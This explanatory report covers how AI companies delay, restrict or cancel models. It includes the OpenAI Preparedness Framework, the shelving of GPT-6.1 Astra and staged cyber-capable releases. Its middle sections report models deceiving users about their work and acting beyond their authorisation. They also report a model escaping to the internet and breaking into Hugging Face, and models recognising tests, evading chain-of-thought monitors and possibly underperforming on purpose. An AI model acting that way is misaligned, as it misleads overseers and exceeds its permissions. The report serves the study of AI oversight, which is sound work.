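# How AI companies decide to delay, restrict or shut down their products

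## What a release decision is and who takes part

A release decision is a developer's choice to launch, limit, delay, shelve, withdraw or close an AI model or a product built on one. For each model, the developer faces this choice before training, after tests, at launch, and again if the running service causes harm or costs more than it earns. Many of the best-documented recent cases come from the American companies OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

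OpenAI made three such decisions in one week of March 2026, closing a running product, cancelling a planned feature and shelving another. On 24 March it announced the end of Sora, its app for generating short videos. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cited a narrower focus and growing demand for compute, the processing power that all the company's products and research use. OpenAI also dropped its plans for video generation inside ChatGPT, as Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*. The next day the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved ChatGPT's "adult mode", a planned feature for sexually explicit conversation that it had already delayed twice. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), OpenAI wanted long-term research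 on explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision.

### The range of decisions

The options differ most in how hard they are to undo. The table runs roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Decision | What the developer does | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Moves a launch to a later date | A launch; the lost weeks stay lost |
| Restricted release | Offers a model, or some of its functions, only to selected users | Widening the list, or cutting off a few known users |
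| Staged release | Opens access in steps, to more users or with more functions each time | Stopping at the current step, or going back one |
| Withdrawal | Disables something already in use, usually at short notice | A repair, and sometimes an outside party's consent |
| Shelving | Stops work towards a launch and sets no new date | Restarting the work, perhaps with a different team |
| Full launch of a hosted product | Opens a service that runs on servers under its control | Switching it off while customers depend on it |
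| Staged shutdown | Ends different parts of a product on different announced dates | Winning back users and partners who have left |
| Publication of a model's weights | Lets anyone download the model itself | Nothing undoes it |

Companies and journalists use these words loosely. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called this a delay but gave no new date, which makes the decision closer to shelving. The difference matters to anyone waiting for the product, and a company that doesn't want to admit to a cancellation has some reason to call it a delay.

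### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model. With a hosted model, the file stays on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and people use the model through an app or an API, which connects it to other companies' software.

A developer that hosts its model keeps a good deal of power over it after launch. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. The new holder can retrain the model for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms and pass on the result, and the developer may never know.

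Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the clearest recent case of a hosted model being withdrawn and then restored. Three days after Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required the company to get permission before any foreign national used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Anthropic then added a classifier, a separate program that screens prompts for a reported weakness, without changing the underlying model. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after the department lifted the order. If people had been running Fable 5 on their own machines, Anthropic could not have complied with the order.

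In July 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, delayed the company's open-weight model for the second time. His post, reproduced in PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*, said OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* reports that he also gave a reason for caution, which was that the company could not take the model back once it was out. OpenAI released it that August. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own assessment had put the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, only 1.2 percentage points behind its best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. Leading open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. OpenAI was therefore about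 to give up control of a model nearly as capable as its best in that field, but withholding it would have kept little from anyone who could already download a rival.

One intermediate option is to offer the model through an API first, watch how people use it, and publish the weights only if the developer is confident that the remaining risk is minimal (*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, 2024). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds access for vetted researchers and downloads for approved users only, though the second option relies on each approved user to keep the file safe. Publishing weights lets people run a model privately on their own machines, allows independent auditing, and reduces dependence on a handful of suppliers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that weight releases have benefits but argues that developers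 should weigh them against the drawbacks each time rather than commit in advance to publishing.

Switching off a hosted service is also an incomplete remedy, because it stops new use but does not retrieve the model's past outputs or undo what people have done with them.

### From pretraining to public release

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its development starts with pretraining, the largest phase, in which it learns from a very large body of data. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. The developer tests the model during and after training. The developer's staff then use it for practical work, which is called internal deployment, before the company releases it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups these steps into research, internal deployment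 and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

A company can delay a model before training begins. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the change and that he wanted time to improve alignment (how far a model does what its developers and users intend, within the limits they set) and the security of the weights. A company cannot withdraw a stolen copy of the weights, just as it cannot withdraw a published one. A model that does not exist yet can do no harm, but nobody can test it either, so the company has to act on what it expects.

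A company can also stop a model later in training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026 on the models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 20 September, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a "Control Room" that OpenAI built to speed up such interventions. It can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. OpenAI built the control into the infrastructure that runs the models, so that each research project does not need its own off switch.

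Test results can then block the next step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets safety thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the company requires extra safeguards. A model that reaches the "High" threshold must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. One that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

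The second rule reflects the risk, easily overlooked in talk of "release", that a model can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Internal deployment increases this risk because staff may give a model access to the open internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company that cancels a launch but keeps using the model internally protects the public from misuse by customers, but it doesn't protect anyone from the model's own conduct.

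### Who takes part

Executives decide whether to release a product. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the result. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that before the SAG makes a recommendation, it reads one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards, and judges how much risk remains. On paper, the safety reviewers have no veto, but a board can in principle overrule or replace executives. These arrangements may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

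Other staff can object or resign. Beaumont attributes the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns that OpenAI's researchers voiced. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic helped bring safety worries into the mainstream. Outside advisers have less leverage. OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed adult mode, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, but the board's role was only to advise.

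Investors can withhold money or threaten to, and a commercial partner can do the same with a contract. Disney had agreed to license characters for Sora and take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, but this gave it little say. eWeek's *From 1M Downloads to Shutdown* relays reports that Disney teams were still working on Sora projects the evening before the shutdown announcement. Amazon, a partner of Anthropic, had far more effect on Fable 5, although it had no formal part in the decision. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies Amazon as the company that found the way around the model's safeguards that led to the government's order.

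Users mostly act by leaving or complaining. Downloads of Sora had fallen 45% by January 2026, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. Users and their families can also sue. By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it told investors that these lawsuits were among the top risks to its business.

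Governments can order a company to restrict a product or request that it do so. The Fable 5 directive to Anthropic was an order. In the same month, the US government requested that OpenAI initially limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, and OpenAI did so. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, describe this as a decision under pressure. OpenAI probably could not have treated the request as optional, since Anthropic had just lost its flagship model. Anthropic complied with its order but objected publicly. In a statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026), it argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new launches.

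### How outsiders learn the reason

Evidence about why a company acted comes in three grades, and much of the confusion about these cases comes from mixing them.

The best source is an on-the-record statement from a named person or an official spokesperson. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", and she and the company have to stand by that. Such statements can still be selective. The one on Sora mentions focus and compute but omits the fall in downloads.

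Press reports from unnamed sources can fill such gaps, but readers cannot judge who is talking or what they want. The Financial Times' account of adult mode relies on anonymous sources, as heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* points out, and two of them said that investors saw little upside in the feature. OpenAI confirmed that it had put the feature on hold and wanted more research. A single article may therefore contain both a confirmed decision and an unconfirmed motive. A claim from an unnamed source can also later be attributed to the company. Axios cited an unnamed source for the end of the Disney deal, while Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) attributed it to OpenAI.

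Outside inference is the weakest of the three, though sometimes no other evidence is available. TechRadar's *OpenAI unexpectedly kills Sora* raised the possibility that Disney had pulled out first and left OpenAI unable to pay for the app. Reports that Disney staff were at work until the night before make that unlikely. Field's inference, that Sora used a massive amount of compute without the revenue to justify it, is better supported because it agrees with what the company said about its priorities.

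Even with good evidence, a decision can rarely be traced to a single reason. Compute is scarce and shared, so a product that earns little also holds back every other project that could use the same chips, which gives the company both a commercial and a technical reason to drop it. Similarly, a safety problem can bring lawsuits that worry investors, giving executives ethical, legal and financial arguments for the same step. The people involved need not agree on which argument matters. OpenAI said that its tighter safety measures of August 2026 were not solely a response to the Hugging Face breach.

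Stated reasons also change over time. Earlier in March 2026, according to Android Authority, the stated reason for adult mode's delay was that OpenAI had higher-priority work. A few weeks later, the stated reason was that OpenAI needed to research its effects on users. Both may have been true throughout. An outsider would need to know which reason, if removed, would have changed the decision, and companies almost never say this publicly.

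## Safety tests and the internal reviews that can stop a launch

OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework explains in some detail how the company intends to use test results to make release decisions. The April 2025 version, which OpenAI began rewriting in August 2026, covers only what the company calls severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It does not cover features such as adult mode. It also excludes political persuasion, which OpenAI removed from the framework in 2025 and now handles through its usage rules.

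### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

The framework tracks three kinds of capability and sets two safety thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering of a biological threat without human help |
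| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

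Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests before deployment. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. To find the most the model can do, testers run it at its strongest settings and use a variant that almost never refuses dangerous requests, since a determined attacker might find a way past the refusals. They still treat the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to draw out the capability.

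The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SAG can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve laboratory studies, attempts by specialists to misuse the model, or tests by an outside organisation. The SAG also considers how sound the tests were, so the rating depends partly on judgement.

A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm. It matches each to particular safeguards, gives evidence of how well these work and estimates the remaining risk. The framework treats harm by a malicious user separately from harm by a misaligned model acting on its own. For a malicious user, OpenAI can argue that the model refuses to help, that monitoring would catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model,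 it can argue that the model could not cause the harm alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that monitoring and restricted permissions would stop it.

The framework therefore sets no threshold for alignment and treats it as one possible safeguard for a model that is already dangerous. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, does include loss of control among the risks whose severity and probability the company estimates.

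OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a wide range of alignment tests. They check whether the model respects warnings, exploits a planted weakness or deceives users about its coding work, and how it behaves when its search tool is broken. The card also includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

Once it has both reports, the SAG can recommend deployment or ask for more evidence about the safeguards. If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it can recommend stronger ones or a different kind of launch. The recommendation then goes to the leadership, under the oversight of the board's SSC.

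In November 2026 OpenAI explained how its checks change as a model moves from research to internal and then external deployment. During research the company cannot yet rely on a model's alignment, so it relies on containment. Frontier models train without live internet access, inside sandboxes (software environments that restrict what a program can do) on isolated virtual machines. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of these sandboxes. Once employees, and later customers, use a model for practical work, it can reach far more, so its alignment and the controls around it matter more. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

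### Which steps bind and which only advise

The table sorts the steps by the force that OpenAI's own texts give them.

| Step | Who acts | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests before deployment | OpenAI's testers | Compulsory for every covered model |
| Rating against the thresholds | SAG | Compulsory, with room for judgement |
| Sufficient safeguards for a High model | OpenAI | Compulsory before deployment |
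| Sufficient safeguards for a Critical model | OpenAI | Compulsory during development as well |
| Opinion on whether the safeguards suffice | SAG | Advice |
| Decision to launch | Leadership | Final, under the board's oversight |
| Safety review between stages | OpenAI | Compulsory |
| SAG's part in the review between stages | SAG | Optional |

The last row depends on the word "may" in OpenAI's November post, which says that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. The 2025 framework is stricter about public launches, since it requires a Capabilities Report to go to the SAG for every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agents for internal use if they substantially advance the frontier. The looser wording therefore matters most when a model moves from research to internal deployment, because the model first gets access to the company's own systems at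 that stage and nobody outside would notice a skipped review.

A High model may not be launched without sufficient safeguards, but executives make the final decision on what is sufficient. The SAG's listed options don't include simply recommending against release. The closest is to find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes, and under the framework the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". But executives who overruled the SAG would have trouble hiding it from their staff. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, and may report a suspected breach of the policy.

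OpenAI once shared the power to stop a launch with Microsoft. In an October 2023 update, OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve either company's decision to deploy a model above a certain level of capability. GPT-4 was the first model the board reviewed. Unlike the board's approval, the SAG's advice today is not a condition of launch.

### Safety cases

For some training runs, OpenAI now prepares a further document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They come from industries where a failure can kill people. The developer has to state its claim (that this model, with this access and in this setting, poses no unacceptable risk), set out the argument and attach evidence to each step, rather than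 just list the tests the model passed. A critic can then see which part of the argument fails if a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing a system as well as deploying one.

OpenAI uses safety cases mainly during development. Earlier frameworks concentrated on the risks of deploying finished models, Altman said in a post reported in Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. OpenAI now writes a safety case before certain reinforcement-learning runs that it expects to increase a model's capabilities significantly.

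The company published initial guidelines on 29 September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of measures:

- **Alignment training.** Researchers review the training data, penalise models that cheat in training, and track whether a model recognises tests, with limits beyond which the work stops.
- **Containment.** They attack their own sandboxes with partly trained frontier models and close the gaps they find.
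- **Monitoring.** A live system can alert an engineer and pause a run automatically, and tamper-proof storage keeps the record of what each agent did.

The commentator thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines also provide for written dissents and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If a run needs all three approvals, the head of safety can block it, whereas the SAG cannot block a launch. thezvi would add the board and some technical staff to the approvers, so that no single level of management holds all the power to refuse. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

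OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody designed. Aircraft parts behave the same way from one aircraft to the next, but a new AI model may have abilities and habits that its predecessor lacked, so evidence about the old model only partly applies to it. By November OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, though by its own account they fall short of what other industries mean by the term. The September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a run with an approved safety case can still produce a model that fails its release review. The reverse is also possible if OpenAI changes how it deploys a model after training.

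### Who can say no at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) compares OpenAI's arrangements with those of its two main rivals. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company draws up a response plan when a model reaches an "alert threshold". Corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council or its Responsibility and Safety Council then review and approve the plan. This gives them more power than OpenAI's SAG, because the company has no agreed plan if they withhold approval. However, the framework names these councils only as examples and does not specify which must approve the plan.

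Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy required high-risk cases to go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. It also called for an "affirmative case", similar to a safety case, that identifies the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them to an acceptable level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which is built around risk reports, so the people who must sign off may have changed.

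According to these texts, a launch can be refused by executives or the board at OpenAI, by an internal council at Google DeepMind, and, in the hardest cases of 2025, by people one step removed from management at Anthropic. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, made an early comparison of three developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that all three set conditions for halting deployment if their safeguards were inadequate, but had so far only expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

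### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model could carry out difficult tasks from start to finish with less human help than earlier ones. OpenAI cancelled the release on 28 September, less than a month after launching the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

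Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the Journal that the new model had become worse in two areas. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also went beyond its authorisation by pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times it turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. The two faults are more serious together, because a user who gets a false account of the work is unlikely to notice that the model overstepped.

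A published figure for the older models gives some idea of the standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, overstepped its limits in 48% of cases in one test, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had declined from that standard but gave no comparable number, so outsiders cannot judge by how much.

The company's stated reasons concern the model's conduct, not a new dangerous capability. GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had the highest cybersecurity rating in the framework. GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet a "bar" for alignment, for which the framework sets no threshold. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports Jain as saying that the bar covered scope, authorisation and how the model reports its work to the user.

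It is also unclear which part of the process stopped the launch. Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing and Jain explained the decision, but she does not mention the SAG or the SSC in her quoted remarks. The formal review may have worked as designed, or executives may have dropped the model before it reached that review. In a television interview that thezvi summarises, Altman presented the cancellation as a normal business decision, saying OpenAI did not ship the model because it would not have been good for users. The Journal called it a rare case of a major AI company cancelling a release over safety. Both descriptions can be true, since a model that misreports its work is risky and also a poor product.

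OpenAI kept the cancelled model's base model, the result of pretraining, and hoped to put it through further reinforcement learning for later GPT-6 models. The cancellation applied to only one of the 6.1 models, and OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Bloomberg (2026) reported that OpenAI had used the time to establish stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

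The safety results were more mixed. The findings that thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes from the system card compare the model mainly with GPT-6 Astra:

| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical, as before |
| Biological and chemical | High |
| AI self-improvement | High, a first for a model that OpenAI has released publicly |
| Most alignment tests | Similar to GPT-6 Astra |
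| Reporting on its own work | More likely to omit obstacles it knew about |
| Recognising tests | More signs of it than in GPT-6 Astra |
| Hiding from monitors that read its reasoning | Better at it in some tests |
| Resisting attempts to get round its refusals | Worse at first; OpenAI then adjusted what the model refuses |

False reporting was half of the case against GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and one row of the table shows that GPT-6.2 Astra also reports less fully than the model it replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". OpenAI still released the model, so its standard for release allows some decline in honesty, presumably if the decline is small enough or the safeguards around the model are strong enough. The quoted comparisons leave out GPT-6.1 Astra, so they don't show how much of the original fault OpenAI removed.

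OpenAI did make its safeguards stricter. It extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, strengthened containment during training and testing, and planned to offer the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group. A model that behaves about as well as GPT-6 Astra may be safer overall under tighter controls, but it is not better aligned, and the controls will matter more as models become able to do more unsupervised.

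### Thresholds that the company sets and judges

OpenAI writes its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The events of August and September 2026 strained this arrangement. If a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

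Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra on 7 August because the model might be Critical, the company's most dangerous category. The work had to move to stricter security controls before it could resume. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, set out the safeguards that a Critical model requires, and linked to the April 2025 framework. Two days later, the company began the launch, with limits on the model's cyber functions. OpenAI had thus specified the safeguards and judged that it had met them within four weeks of the pause, while a flagship product was waiting to launch.

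OpenAI also decides how much outside checking it gets. Under its framework, it commits to third-party tests when it thinks a deployment warrants them and they are available and feasible. When the 2025 version appeared, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The same version lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection.

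A company can enforce its own safety thresholds even when doing so hurts its business. OpenAI gave its flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the highest rating, although a company that cared only about launching would have had good reason to give it a lower one. OpenAI then cancelled the model weeks before the planned launch, on the eve of its annual developer conference. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, Anthropic launched a new model on the day the news came out. But when companies judge themselves, it is hard for anyone else to know about the cases in which they should have refused to launch and didn't.

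OpenAI has answered this criticism in part by signing agreements with four independent assessors in November. Their public reports could give people a clearer view of how developers manage risk, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In December the company proposed thresholds that all leading developers would share. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму* (2026) reports that each developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing the next threshold, so that careful companies would not lose business to careless ones. Shared thresholds would stop a single company from changing its own thresholds, but the proposal helps only if someone other than the developer checks the demonstration.

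### Tests that a model may recognise

An alignment test is meant to show how a model will behave in ordinary use. If the model can tell it is being tested, it may behave better than usual, which makes the result a poor guide to real work. The framework already included instructions for a related problem, a model that hides its capabilities during tests. Testers are to find a way to overcome this or assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

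OpenAI's newest models make safety testing harder. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more awareness of being tested than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it is better at evading the monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. Reading that reasoning is one of the main ways to find out whether a model is behaving well only because it is being tested. thezvi argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests have become less reliable. He also suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra deliberately underperformed in some biological tests. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress there, while one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Differences between the two sets of tests could also explain the gap.

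*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* made a similar complaint about the previous model, arguing that OpenAI drew firmer conclusions about Astra's alignment than the evidence allowed and that some of the improved behaviour could be a warning sign. Six days after the launch, OpenAI qualified its claims in the change log of Astra's system card. It wrote that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should take the model's awareness of tests into account. That caution applies directly to the 0% figure for overstepping limits.

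During training and before deployment, the company also measures how well monitors can detect misconduct from a model's reasoning and actions. It has guidelines to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model in training, so that the model gets no reward for making its reasoning look innocent.

Test awareness weakens passing results more than failing ones. A model that fails an alignment test has shown the fault whether or not it recognized the test, but one that passes may be well aligned or may have recognized the test. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra therefore rests on firmer evidence than the approval of the model before it or the one after it.

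### Persistence and obedience

Jain described the choice behind the cancellation as a trade-off OpenAI has to make between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a model meets an obstacle. An agent that stops to ask at every difficulty is safe but of little use for long tasks, while one that never gives up will look for another way, which may be one that nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, and Beaumont reports that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

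The internet breach of 20 September involved a different model but the same tension between completing a task and obeying restrictions. To complete a search task, the agent used its unauthorised access to ask a public chatbot a question. Reinforcement learning encourages this kind of persistence, and the model learns that unauthorised methods work unless the graders also penalise them.

Customers also encourage companies to make models more persistent. They pay for agents that finish difficult work, and they notice more quickly when a model gives up than when it exceeds its permissions and leaves this out of its report. A company that tuned its models only to user satisfaction would probably make them more persistent without ever deciding to. Separate tests of whether models stay within their permissions and report honestly help counter this, but someone still has to decide how many failures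 to accept for a given amount of useful work. Jain called OpenAI's standard for safety and alignment "extremely high" but did not give such a number.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had acknowledged the problem at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. He said a model can become very good at achieving a goal and still act against what the person intended, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. He added that the company had to be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling when it lacked confidence in safety. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra 25 days after the launch.

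## Releasing a model to selected users first

A developer that thinks a model is too risky for general release can offer it to selected users instead of shelving it. Everyone else gets a more limited version, or nothing yet. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did this in 2026 for much the same reason. Their newest models were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the companies wanted the people who defend computer systems to have them before attackers did.

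### GPT-2 and the scale from closed to open

The best-known early example is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. In the meantime, it gave the larger versions to Cornell University and a few other research partners to study.

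In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman and colleagues (2019) reported that people on public forums had discussed misusing GPT-2, but they found no evidence that anyone had carried it out. In a survey by the Cornell partners, readers gave text from the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, so releasing the largest version seemed to add little danger. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text, which was not accurate enough to rely on alone.

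The lack of misuse may mean that the staged release worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The commentator thezvi takes the second view in *Claude Mythos*, though he thinks the worry was reasonable at the time. OpenAI also had less control than it seemed to, because in August 2019 two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the largest version, which cost them about $50,000 in computing.

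*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, who was also lead author of the 2019 report, sets out six options on a scale from closed to open. A fully closed model stays inside the company. The next three options are staged release, hosted access through the developer's own website or app, and access through an API. A downloadable model gives people the weights, and a fully open one adds the training data and code. Towards the closed end, the developer can prevent more misuse, but outsiders can check fewer of its claims and more power stays with a few companies. The scale mainly measures how much the developer hands over. In the 2026 releases, it mattered just as much who received the model. The same model could be open to millions of people for ordinary work but only to a few dozen organisations for hacking.

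### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of the cyber capabilities it showed in testing. According to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*, the model scored 0.83 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software, while Anthropic's previous best model scored 0.67. It solved every exercise in Cybench, a set drawn from security competitions, so that test could no longer measure improvement.

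The model had also found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Particle.news' *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing, Restricts Access to Claude Mythos Cyber Model* mentions one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic reported that Mythos could turn such flaws into working attacks with little human help. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the company's argument that other models would soon have the same abilities, perhaps in the hands of people not committed to using them safely.

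Anthropic attributes the model's skill at hacking to its general skill with code. A developer can't easily train the hacking skill out of such a model and keep the useful coding skill, which makes it more attractive to limit who uses the model.

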